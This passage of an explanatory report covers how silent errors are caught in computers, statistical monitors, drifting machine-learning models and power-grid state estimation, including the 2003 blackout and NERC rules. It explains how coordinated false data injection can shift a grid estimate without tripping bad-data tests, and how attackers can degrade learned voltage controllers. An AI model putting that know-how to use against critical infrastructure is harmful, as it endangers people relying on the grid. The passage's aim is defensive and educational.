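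A method that uses fewer resources is to run the same calculation twice on one processor. Xia and colleagues repeat only the part of training where errors are both harmful and hard to see, and use simpler monitoring elsewhere. This adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time. Repeating a calculation works against momentary faults, which are unlikely to occur twice in the same way, but it can miss a permanent defect that produces the same wrong answer both times.

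Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a checksum can test a matrix product without repeating it. Take these two matrices and their product:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| A × B | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

Adding up the columns of A gives 4 and 6. Multiplying that pair by B gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72. The columns of the product should have the same totals, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

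Suppose a single flipped bit turns the 22 into 30. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72, so something in it is wrong. According to a matching check on the rows, which uses the row totals of B, the first row should add up to 41, but it adds up to 49. The faulty number must be where the first row meets the second column. Both totals are too high by 8, so subtracting 8 restores the 22.

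For matrices this small, the check takes almost as much computation as doing the work again. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the usual method needs a billion multiplications, and the column check adds about a million, or 0.1%. Moving the extra data adds to the overhead in practice.

The checksum misses any error that was in A or B before the totals were calculated. If the 4 in A had already become a 5, the product and the prediction would both use the 5 and agree. The checksum also misses errors that cancel out in every row and column. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a chip with no fault, so engineers have to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance are missed. The steps between matrix products need some other check.

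Dr. DNA, a statistical method from Meta, learns the normal pattern of values inside a neural network and checks for departures from it. In tests on ten models, it detected 95% of corruptions on average, with less than 2.5% added delay. Like any monitor of this kind, it can only detect errors that make the pattern look unusual.

Finally, a computer can periodically run a calculation whose correct answer is already known. This needs no second processor, and a one-second test every ten minutes takes less than 0.2% of the machine's time. But a permanent defect that appears at a random moment would go unnoticed for five minutes on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about eight kilometres. The tests would also miss almost all momentary faults, because these would occur between tests.

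A defect also goes undetected if the test never uses the faulty circuit in a way that exposes it. Tung and colleagues checked one representative test program against 6,925 possible fault locations and kept only 1,507 for their simulations, because the program's data didn't exercise the rest. A computer with a fault in any of the other 5,418 locations could pass that test no matter how often the test ran.

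## How can a monitor notice an error that grows slowly?

If a sensor whose readings normally scatter by about one degree starts reading consistently half a degree high, no single reading looks odd, because half a degree is well within the usual scatter. A monitor has to consider many readings together to notice the error.

### Why a fixed threshold is slow

Engineers often measure residuals in standard deviations, or sigmas, where one sigma is the typical size of the noise. A common rule raises an alarm when a residual exceeds three sigma. If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, a healthy sensor triggers the alarm with probability 0.00135 per reading, or once every 741 readings on average. Once a lasting error adds half a sigma, noise above 2.5 sigma is enough to trigger the alarm, so the probability rises to 0.0062 per reading and the alarm takes 161 readings on average.

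The rule takes a long time to raise an alarm because it checks each reading alone. Even a hundred slightly high readings in a row don't count toward an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, points out that this ignores useful information in the recent history.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the deviations:

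S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

x_t is the latest residual in sigmas, and S_t is the total after that reading. The total starts at zero. At each reading, the monitor adds the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and replaces any negative result with zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h.

Subtracting the allowance k pulls the total back down while the sensor is healthy. Otherwise, ordinary noise would make the total wander further and further from zero. The reset stops months of healthy readings from building up a large negative total, which a new error would have to cancel before an alarm could sound.

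Bourazas gives an example with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, in which the average is about 0.45 sigma higher from sample 11 onward. The total was zero after sample 7.

| Sample | Deviation (sigmas) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

The alarm sounds at sample 13, although no deviation reached three sigma. Detection after three samples was lucky, since it takes about 22 on average with these settings.

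The best allowance, k, is half the shift that the monitor is meant to catch. According to Bourazas, no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches a shift of that size sooner on average. For a shift of 0.5, k is therefore 0.25. Each reading after the shift adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, so the total should reach 8 after about 32 readings. The average in tables from the statistical software company SAS is slightly lower, at 28.76, because the reset stops noise from pushing the total below zero.

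| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma threshold | 741 | 161 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 737 | 29 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 10 | 2,072 | 37 |

For a grid sensor that reports every four seconds, 29 readings take just under two minutes, while the threshold needs almost 11 minutes. For a trading model with one result per trading day, 29 readings take about six weeks, while the threshold needs about 32 weeks.

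These figures cover only upward shifts. To catch downward shifts as well, the monitor keeps a second running total, which doubles the number of false alarms.

The advantage also appears in real data. On escalator-maintenance records, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that a cumulative sum had accumulated enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart with fixed limits never raised one. In finance, IBM Research summarises a paper in which the method took 40 months to detect fund managers who were only matching their benchmark. The 40 years often quoted for such a judgement is an industry saying, not the result of a competing test.

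Fixed thresholds still detect large jumps faster than cumulative sums do. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a fixed threshold takes an average of 2.00 readings to detect a three-sigma shift, a typical cumulative sum takes 2.57, and engineers often run both.

An error that keeps growing falls between these cases. Suppose it starts at zero and grows by 0.01 sigma per reading. Ignoring noise, the total starts to climb after reading 25, when the error passes the allowance of 0.25, and it reaches 8 at about reading 65. The three-sigma threshold has an even chance of being crossed by about reading 94. The gap between the two methods is narrower than for a constant shift because a growing error eventually becomes large enough to cross any threshold.

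### The price of fewer false alarms

A false alarm every 737 readings is acceptable for the daily trading model, because it happens about once every three years. The same rate produces a false alarm every 49 minutes for the sensor that is read every four seconds. A control room with 1,000 such sensors would get one every three seconds.

Raising the limit, h, reduces false alarms. By an approximation in Bourazas's course, an h of about 26.4 gives one false alarm per sensor per year. The monitor then needs about 102 readings, or seven minutes, to catch the half-sigma shift. False alarms become more than 10,000 times rarer, while detection takes only three and a half times as long, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h and the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. A fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate would be about 5.2 sigma and would take about four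 weeks to catch the shift.

Even then, 1,000 sensors produce nearly three false alarms a day. If each sensor fails once in ten years, ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who dismisses every alarm will usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break.

All these figures assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the last. In grids and markets it often isn't, since a hot hour usually follows another hot hour. Bourazas gives the example of a cumulative sum designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings. When neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, it gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and test only the prediction errors. Grid operators also test many residuals at once with a chi-square test, which the next section explains.

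### Comparing today's inputs with the training data

A residual requires a second estimate of the right value, and a learned model often has none when it makes a prediction. Engineers can still check whether its inputs resemble the data it learned from. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure of this kind in credit scoring. To calculate it, an analyst divides the values of an input into groups and compares each group's share of the new data, P, with its share of the training data, Q:

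PSI = sum over all groups of (P − Q) × ln(P / Q)

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and each of four temperature bands held a quarter of its training data. This summer has been hotter.

| Temperature band | Training share (Q) | Current share (P) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Warm | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Mild | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Cold | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
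| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

An index of 0.228 is a small change under the rule of thumb quoted in *A critical review*, which covers values from 0.1 to 0.25. It is a significant change under the one quoted in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, where the threshold is 0.2. Neither rule accounts for sample size. With four groups and only 30 new readings, the index averages about 0.1 by chance even when nothing has changed. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two data sets.

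Checking each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs combine. For example, hot days and windless days may each be as common as before but now arrive together, which matters a great deal to a grid that depends on wind farms. Detecting this change requires testing both inputs together.

### Normal inputs, wrong answers

A model can also fail when its inputs haven't changed. Suppose the demand model learned that a 35-degree evening requires 50 gigawatts. Over the next few years households buy air conditioners, and an evening at that temperature now requires 52. The weather hasn't changed, so the stability index for temperature is zero, but the forecast is about 4% too low.

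Researchers call this change in the relation between inputs and outcome "real drift", and a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting real drift typically requires the true outcomes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, without outcomes, a monitor can detect a change only if the inputs change too. No test on temperature alone can therefore detect the effect of the air conditioners, so someone has to compare the forecasts with actual demand.

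A monitor can check a forecast of electricity demand within hours or days, but it must wait 20 trading days to check a share price forecast made that far ahead. The cumulative sum from the earlier example would then need about 49 trading days in all, or ten weeks, to detect the error. Share price forecasts made on neighbouring days also cover mostly the same period, so their errors are correlated and cause extra false alarms. The same delay affects banks' ongoing monitoring of their models, which a later section covers.

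Some outcomes are never recorded. If a car's software classifies a distant shape as a plastic bag and the car drives on, usually nobody records what the shape was. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a drift test for such cases, says that outcomes can take too long to become available, "if ever". *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls it unrealistic to expect an outcome for every case in a live system and describes methods that need outcomes for only some cases. But checking fewer cases lengthens the delay before a monitor detects an error. If people check one case in 100, a monitor that needs 29 checked cases has to wait for about 2,900 cases.

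### Baselines and models that absorb the error

Many monitors compare new readings with recent ones so that seasons and normal wear don't trigger alarms, but a slow error can then become part of the baseline. If a monitor compares each reading with the average of the previous 20, the error that grows by 0.01 sigma per reading produces a gap of only about 0.1 sigma, however large the error becomes. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.25 sigma would never accumulate a gap that small.

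A fixed baseline avoids this problem but counts every harmless change as evidence of a fault. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on quantum-encrypted links, uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade the moving baseline, but the fixed one eventually catches it. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) tests another remedy, which is to stop updating the slow baseline whenever the recent average moves away from it, so that the error stays visible. But if the change is legitimate, the alarm won't clear until someone resets the baseline by hand.

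The result also depends on which periods the monitor compares. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives an example in which an average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. A monitor that compares the first half of the record with the second finds a difference of only about 5. The paper also argues that engineers can rarely verify whether a detected drift was real. In its tests on 11 data sets, conventional models often predicted better than models with drift detectors. That is a reason to retrain on a schedule, but retraining doesn't reveal a broken sensor.

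Models that relearn continuously create a similar problem. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) attached a form of cumulative-sum monitor to a model that updated itself after every outcome. On simulated market data, the monitor caught none of 1,080 changes, but it caught 913 when attached to a similar model without the adaptive parts. The adaptive model had recovered its accuracy before enough errors added up to trigger the monitor. Larger changes were sometimes harder to catch because the model relearned faster. In another simulation, the monitor caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of changes that raised it by 50 points.

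A missed alarm of this kind does little harm if the world really changed and the model learned the new pattern correctly. But if the recorded outcomes were wrong, a low error rate means only that the model's predictions now match the wrong records. One remedy is to turn off adaptation, but that lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points after the most severe simulated change. Comparing average error rates in older and newer stretches of data worked better than adding up errors. A monitor that did this caught 1,063 of the 1,080 market changes with the adaptive model still running.

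Adaptation can also cause too many alarms. On a stream of insect-sensor data with one real change, Minato and colleagues' cumulative monitor raised 86 alarms with the adaptive model and seven with a simpler one. The adaptive model kept replacing parts of itself in response to noise, and each untrained replacement made a burst of mistakes that looked like a real change.

Models may also hide contradictions in their inputs. If three meters on the same line read 100, 100 and 130 megawatts, a program that passes on only the average reports 110, a plausible number that gives no sign of the disagreement. *Smoothing Inconsistencies*, an unsigned opinion post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls this the most dangerous structural flaw of AI in critical systems. It offers no data, and its claim that better models hide more warning signs is speculation. But averaging does hide disagreement,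 and an easy precaution is to record how far apart the readings are before combining them.

### How long silent failures have lasted

Public evidence on detection delays is thin. The August 2026 dataset from Bajaj, in which 19 of 36 verifiable incidents were silent, also gives detection times, which vary greatly by type of failure:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median hours to detection |
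|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Integration, such as stale data reaching a model | 10 | 4 | 48 |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 72 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| Evaluation, where the tests or monitors are at fault | 5 | 5 | 720 |
| All | 36 | 19 | 72 |

The ranking is plausible, because an overloaded server, unlike a broken monitor, produces error messages. The numbers are less credible. If people discovered 19 of the 36 incidents only after weeks or months, as Bajaj's definition of "silent" requires, the overall median should be at least a few weeks, not 72 hours. Bajaj also puts the gap between infrastructure and evaluation failures at six orders of magnitude, but 720 hours is only 360 times as long as two hours. Evaluation failures count as silent by definition, and excluding them lowers the silent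 share from 53% to 45%.

The choice of incidents matters even more. Public records favour severe cases, and Bajaj acknowledges that law and finance are over-represented. Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second engineer checked the failure types of 20 incidents and agreed every time, but did not check the detection times. The collection mainly covers language models, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a grid operator or a carmaker would notice a fault.

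*When Errors Become Narratives* points out that its collection also excludes undiscovered failures, so nobody knows how long the longest delays are. *FailureAtlas* adds that most organisations haven't built the means to notice silent failures.

A collection of incidents from inside a company shows nearly the opposite. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, examined 156 high-severity incidents on a large platform that runs language models and found that automatic monitoring had detected 74% of them. An operations team had already recognised and handled these incidents, so most were probably failures that were easy to notice. Neither 53% nor 74% is a reliable estimate for AI systems in general.

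## How can grid operators end up with a false picture of the grid?

No single instrument measures a whole power grid, so control-room software combines many separate readings, some of them minutes old and some of them wrong, into one estimate of the grid's condition. A statistical test then checks whether the readings agree. The test is good at catching one broken meter, but it can miss several faulty meters whose errors are consistent with each other, and it depends on an accurate map of the grid.

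### Estimating the state

State estimation calculates a system's most likely condition, or state, from many imperfect measurements. A grid's state consists of the voltage at every bus (a connection point, roughly a substation) and its phase angle, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. From these values, the software can calculate the power flow on every line. Conventional meters measure voltages, line flows, and the power entering or leaving each bus, but not phase angles.

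*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the standard model:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, and e is the list of meter errors. The function h uses physics to calculate what each meter should read if the grid is in state x. It depends on the electrical properties of the lines and on which lines are in service. If that information is wrong, h is wrong, even if every meter is accurate.

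The estimator looks for the state that makes this sum as small as possible:

J = sum over all meters of ((z_i − h_i(x)) / σ_i)²

σ_i is the typical error of meter i, so each term is a squared residual in sigmas. Dividing by σ_i gives accurate meters more weight, which is why engineers call the result a weighted least-squares estimate. The equations are nonlinear, so the software starts from a guess and keeps adjusting it until J stops falling. Sometimes it never settles on an answer.

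Other programs then rely on the estimate. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of a line or power station to find out whether the rest of the grid could cope. Economic dispatch, which the SCED program performs in Texas, sets each generator's output. Neither has an independent source of data about the grid, so errors in the estimate carry through to both.

### Testing for bad data

Suppose three meters measure the same voltage, each with a typical error of 0.02, and read 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98, where 1.00 is the nominal value. The best estimate is the average, 1.00. The residuals are 0, 0.02 and −0.02, or 0, 1 and −1 times the typical error. Squaring these multiples and adding them gives J = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

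If the meters are healthy and their errors follow the normal distribution, J follows a chi-square distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With three readings and one unknown, there are two degrees of freedom and J stays below 5.99 in 95% of cases, so a J of 2 is unremarkable.

| What is wrong | Readings | Estimate | J | Alarm? |
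|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | No |
| First meter 0.5 too high | 1.50, 1.02, 0.98 | 1.17 | 419 | Yes |
| First two meters 0.5 too high | 1.50, 1.52, 0.98 | 1.33 | 469 | Yes |
| All three meters 0.5 too high | 1.50, 1.52, 1.48 | 1.50 | 2 | No |

After an alarm, the software must identify which reading to reject. A method from 1970 removes the reading with the largest residual and runs the estimate again. This works with one bad meter, because removing the 1.50 brings the estimate back to 1.00. With two bad meters, the method removes the 0.98, which is the only correct reading. The remaining two agree on 1.51, J falls to 0.5, and the alarm clears. Later methods search for groups of bad readings, but with only three meters no method can determine whether one or two are wrong.

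When all three meters are wrong by the same amount, nothing in the readings reveals the error. They agree as well as they did before, so J is still 2.

The test can also miss small errors. The first meter could read nearly 0.05 too high, making the estimate about 0.016 too high, before J reached the 95% limit of 5.99. A lower limit would catch smaller errors but cause more false alarms, and even the 95% limit would cause about 14 a day on a healthy grid if the estimator ran every five minutes. A 99% limit, 9.21 in this example, would cut that to about three.

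With only one meter, as with the heater's single thermometer, the test can't reveal any error, because J is always zero.

### Errors that leave the residuals unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that undetectable errors exist on grids of any size. They used a simplified linear model, in which h becomes a fixed table of numbers, H, and the readings are z = Hx + e.

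Suppose someone wants to shift the estimated state by an amount c. They add the error a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings are what the meters would show, noise included, if the grid really were in the false state. The residuals are therefore the same as before, so J doesn't change and no limit on J can catch the error.

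In the three-meter example, H is a column of three ones and c is 0.5, so every reading must be off by 0.5. If a fourth meter measured something that rises twice as fast as the voltage, its reading would have to be off by 1.0, because an error of 0.5 would change the residuals.

An attacker needs to alter only some of the grid's meters, because each reading depends mainly on conditions nearby. In simulations on the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually shift one chosen value by altering ten meters.

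In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns. The attacker must also alter the readings, either at the meters, many of which are in protected substations, or on the way to the estimator. Experienced operators may still notice something odd. The linear model is also less accurate on large grids, although later researchers have designed attacks for the full nonlinear equations.

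Accidental errors are much less likely to fit the pattern, since errors in different kinds of meters would have to match. The most likely exceptions are errors with a shared cause, such as one wrong scaling factor for all the voltage meters at a substation. The proof therefore matters most for deliberate tampering, because an attacker can calculate the pattern.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

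An estimator can also fail because its map of the grid is wrong. This happened on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, which affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 megawatts and the cost in the United States at $4–10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days. The programs that failed were conventional software, not AI.

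The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), watched for trouble across a wider region.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator can't match its readings, because its map shows an out-of-service line as working |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the map and run the tools by hand, but forgets to turn the estimator's five-minute timer back on |
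| 13:31 | A generating unit that supports Cleveland, Eastlake 5, shuts down |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects, but MISO's map still shows it as working |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working at about this time |
| 14:40 | MISO's staff discover that the timer is off and restart it, but the estimator fails again |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of three major lines |
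| 15:32 | FirstEnergy loses the second |
| 15:41 | FirstEnergy loses the third, as MISO's contingency analysis starts working again |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects and the failure spreads across the region |

MISO's estimator gave a useful warning at 12:15, when its solution differed from the meter readings by more than the acceptable error. The readings were correct, but the estimator's model of the grid was wrong. After the first repair, the estimator was silently off for about an hour and a half while the analyst, who had gone to lunch, believed it was running.

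The second map error took longer to fix because a MISO operator gave a wrong answer. At 15:09 a system engineer suspected the line in southern Ohio, but the operator said it was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes looking for a solution on that assumption, until the operator phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and learned that the line was out. The line's loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered to the blackout only because it kept MISO's estimator from working.

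FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and no other program checked that it was working. The operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. At 14:41 the main server failed. A backup took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. The servers automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff didn't check with the control room. Meanwhile, some chart recorders kept scrolling paper and drawing a flat line at the last valid value.

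American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report that a shared line had disconnected and reconnected, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and so saw no problem. Control room staff took about 88 minutes to tell the computer staff that the alarms had failed. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

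FirstEnergy's measurements were mostly sound throughout, and its system kept sending valid data to MISO and AEP. MISO received the signal that circuit breakers on the first lost line had opened, but its software didn't associate the breakers with the line, so another MISO tool, which monitored key routes for overloads, kept treating the line as available. The tool gave obsolete results and didn't predict the overload that followed when the second line failed.

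Better software might not have saved the three lines, which disconnected because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings at the time. But according to the investigators' simulations, the grid could no longer withstand any single further failure once the first line disconnected at 15:05. With a working estimator, the operators could have seen this an hour before the collapse. They would then have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and by 15:46 even that may have been too late. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called first for mandatory reliability rules, and the next section covers the rules that followed.

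### When a learned model estimates the state

A neural network can learn to estimate the grid's state directly from readings, without solving the equations each time. This is faster, but the network returns an answer for any input, which removes a warning sign. When the map in MISO's estimator was wrong, the estimator couldn't find an acceptable solution, so staff knew there was a problem. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) warns that unfamiliar inputs may produce inaccurate or physically inconsistent states even when the network did well in validation.

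Engineers can restore part of the warning by feeding the network's answer into h(x) and comparing the result with the readings, which takes little computation. This check would expose an answer that doesn't match the readings, but it wouldn't expose false readings of the form a = Hc if the network's answer fit them.

Falas and colleagues tried to build the physics into the network. During training, they penalised it for wrong answers and for answers that broke the power-flow equations, and varied the balance between the two penalties. They trained it on 14,822 clean snapshots of the IEEE 118-bus system and then gave it false data for areas of 10 to 16 buses. The simulated attacker could change power readings by up to 75%, as long as the results obeyed the power-flow equations and kept the residuals within their normal range.

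The changing balance reduced the average error by 55% compared with a network that used fixed penalties. When the attacker also had to imitate the normal pattern of residuals at each bus, the new network's error rose by 71%, compared with 177% for the fixed version. Results varied widely around these averages, with the error nearly quadrupling in one area and falling slightly in another.

The physics is of limited help because the false data obey the same equations and describe a possible state of the grid, though not its actual one. The study also compares the network only with other neural networks, so it doesn't show whether a conventional estimator would have done better or worse on the same data.

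Communication failures can also distort the estimate. Meters usually report through a remote terminal unit, which collects their readings at a substation. If the unit fails, the readings may go missing or arrive as zeros. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) points out that a missing reading only takes away information, whereas a false zero adds a badly wrong equation. In the three-meter example, losing the 0.98 reading moves the estimate from 1.00 to 1.01, while replacing it with a zero moves the estimate to 0.67.

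That single zero gives a J of about 1,700, so the test catches it easily. But if all three meters report through the failed unit, the estimate is zero and so is J, which looks like perfect agreement. A range check would reject a voltage of zero but not a power flow of zero, which is normal for a line that is out of service. Detecting the error would then require readings from neighbouring substations.

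*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* simulates this failure by setting every reading to zero at a random 15% of buses. In a separate test, it raises the share of grossly wrong readings from 15% to 30% and finds that its learned estimators lose little accuracy. Scattered errors are easier to handle, though, because the good readings around them still agree with each other.

### When a learned model chooses the action

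A learned controller may skip the estimate and turn readings directly into commands. People then have no estimated state to inspect and no J to test, unless engineers run a conventional estimator alongside the controller. The evidence on how such controllers handle bad data comes from simulations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of one branch of the field, reports that a significant gap remains between the usual test grids and real ones.

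In one of these simulations, wrong stored settings did far more harm than noisy sensors. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) combines the layout of a real German local grid with invented future demand from electric cars and heat pumps. A learned classifier decides whether any voltage or line load has broken its limits. A learned controller reduces solar output or electricity use only when the classifier finds a violation. Both rely on readings from only 10% of the buses.

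| Condition | Reduction in the total size of violations | Violations the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate readings and settings | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Noisy readings | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Wrong line settings | 79.6% | 9.2% |

For the last row, Hoppe and colleagues added random errors, typically of 5%, to the stored properties of each line, such as its resistance. They trained the models on this faulty description of the grid and tested them on the correct one. The faulty description seems to have made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller learned to intervene too little. No sensor was wrong, so testing the sensors would have found nothing. Correcting the stored properties afterwards wouldn't have helped either without retraining. The experiment appears to use a single set of random errors, and another set might have made the controller intervene too much.

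Noise is harmless partly because it is random. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) altered the readings on purpose. Their learned controller adjusts batteries, solar inverters and other equipment on the IEEE 123-bus system once an hour. With correct readings, they counted 650 voltage violations over 50 simulated days, where a violation is a bus voltage more than 5% from nominal. They then assumed an attacker who knew the controller's parameters and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal.

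A simple attack, which calculates its changes in one step, raised the count to 3,000. A second attack, which refines its changes over 20 steps, raised it to 5,437, even though only 44% of its changes were as large as the limit allowed, compared with 92% for the simple attack. The size of a reading's error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do.

Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on altered readings. The controller trained against the refined attack had no violations under either attack. The one trained against the simple attack still had 257 violations under the refined attack, so the protection depends on anticipating the right kind of attack. Neither controller performed worse than the original on correct readings. The attacker in these tests had unusually complete knowledge of the controller, and the altered readings didn't have to pass a bad-data test. A change of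 0.1 is twice the permitted deviation from nominal, so many of the altered readings would probably have set off an ordinary voltage alarm.

Errors can also come from using forecasts in place of measurements. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, simulated a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. They first tested a fixed rule that adjusts five generators to match demand, changing only the demand figures it received. A run ended when the grid could no longer balance supply and demand or the network broke apart.

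| Demand figures | Typical error in total demand | Average survival, in five-minute steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecasts | 151 MW | 1,337 |
| Forecasts corrected with noisy measurements | 119 MW | 2,261 |
| True demand | 0 | 2,540 |

Cutting the error by about a fifth let the grid survive 69% longer, for nearly eight days instead of less than five. The exact gain is uncertain because each kind of data had only 15 scenarios, and survival varied widely among them. In some scenarios the grid survived longer with the corrected figures than with the true ones. The rule ignored how full the grid's battery was, so a wrong demand figure could by chance leave the battery with more room for a later surplus.

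Hu and colleagues then trained five neural-network controllers on true demand in a somewhat different set-up and tested them with all three kinds of figures. All 75 runs reached the limit of 3,000 steps. Good battery management would explain this more simply than a tolerance of bad data in learned controllers. A fixed rule that was given the true demand and kept the battery about half full reached the limit in all five of its runs, and the networks' training had rewarded them for managing the battery in much the same way. However, nobody tested that rule on uncorrected forecasts. The demand figures also made up only 37 of the networks' 187 inputs. The rest were accurate and included the true load on every line, so they supplied much of the information that the forecasts got wrong.

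## What checks do grid operators run on their data and their AI tools?

After the 2003 blackout, the United States made its reliability rules for the grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Two of the rules deal with false or missing information in control rooms. They apply to any software a control room uses, so a learned model must meet the same requirements as a conventional program.

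NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* covers reliability coordinators such as MISO. FERC approved it in September 2016, thirteen years after the 2003 blackout. *TOP-010-1(i)* has similar requirements for transmission operators, which run the lines, and balancing authorities, which match supply with demand.

Under that standard, a coordinator must have a procedure for judging the quality of its real-time data, showing the result to its operators and resolving problems with whoever supplied the data. It needs a similar procedure for the analysis it bases on the data. It must also have an "alarm process monitor", which notifies the operators if the alarm software fails.

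### Alarms, data and analysis

The alarm rule is the most concrete of the three. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples. In a typical design, the alarm program sends a signal every few seconds while it is running, and a timer alerts the operators if the signal stops. Such a monitor could have alerted FirstEnergy's control room to its stalled alarms almost at once. The servers automatically paged the computer staff that afternoon, but the rule requires that the operators themselves be notified.

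A simple heartbeat might still have missed the frozen alarms after the restart, when diagnostics showed every process running. A better test would feed in a dummy alarm at intervals and check that it reached the operators' screens, but the standard doesn't specify a method. According to one response to a NERC consultation, the first draft specified an "independent" monitor. The final requirement omits that word, so a monitor could run on the same server as the alarms and fail with it.

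The data rule leaves even more to the operator. The first draft, NERC's *IRO-018-1* (2015), required every procedure to cover certain problems, including values outside a set range, values that hadn't updated within a set time, and values that staff had entered by hand to override a meter. Manual values can easily cause silent errors, because someone can enter one while a meter is under repair and forget to remove it. The same consultation response described this as micromanagement. The final version requires only "criteria", which each coordinator chooses, so one control room could flag a reading after 30 seconds without an update and another after ten minutes.

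NERC suggests judging the quality of analysis by criteria such as a solution's tolerance and its mismatch with real-time data. MISO's estimator failed this kind of test at 12:15 on the day of the blackout. Engineers would have to add such a test to a learned estimator.

The analysis rule would not normally cover a forecast of tomorrow's demand, although ERCOT already uses learned models for forecasting. The rule covers only real-time assessments, which evaluate the grid's present condition and what would happen if a line or power station failed. It applies to reliability coordinators and transmission operators but not to balancing authorities.

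### How often, and what happens when a tool fails

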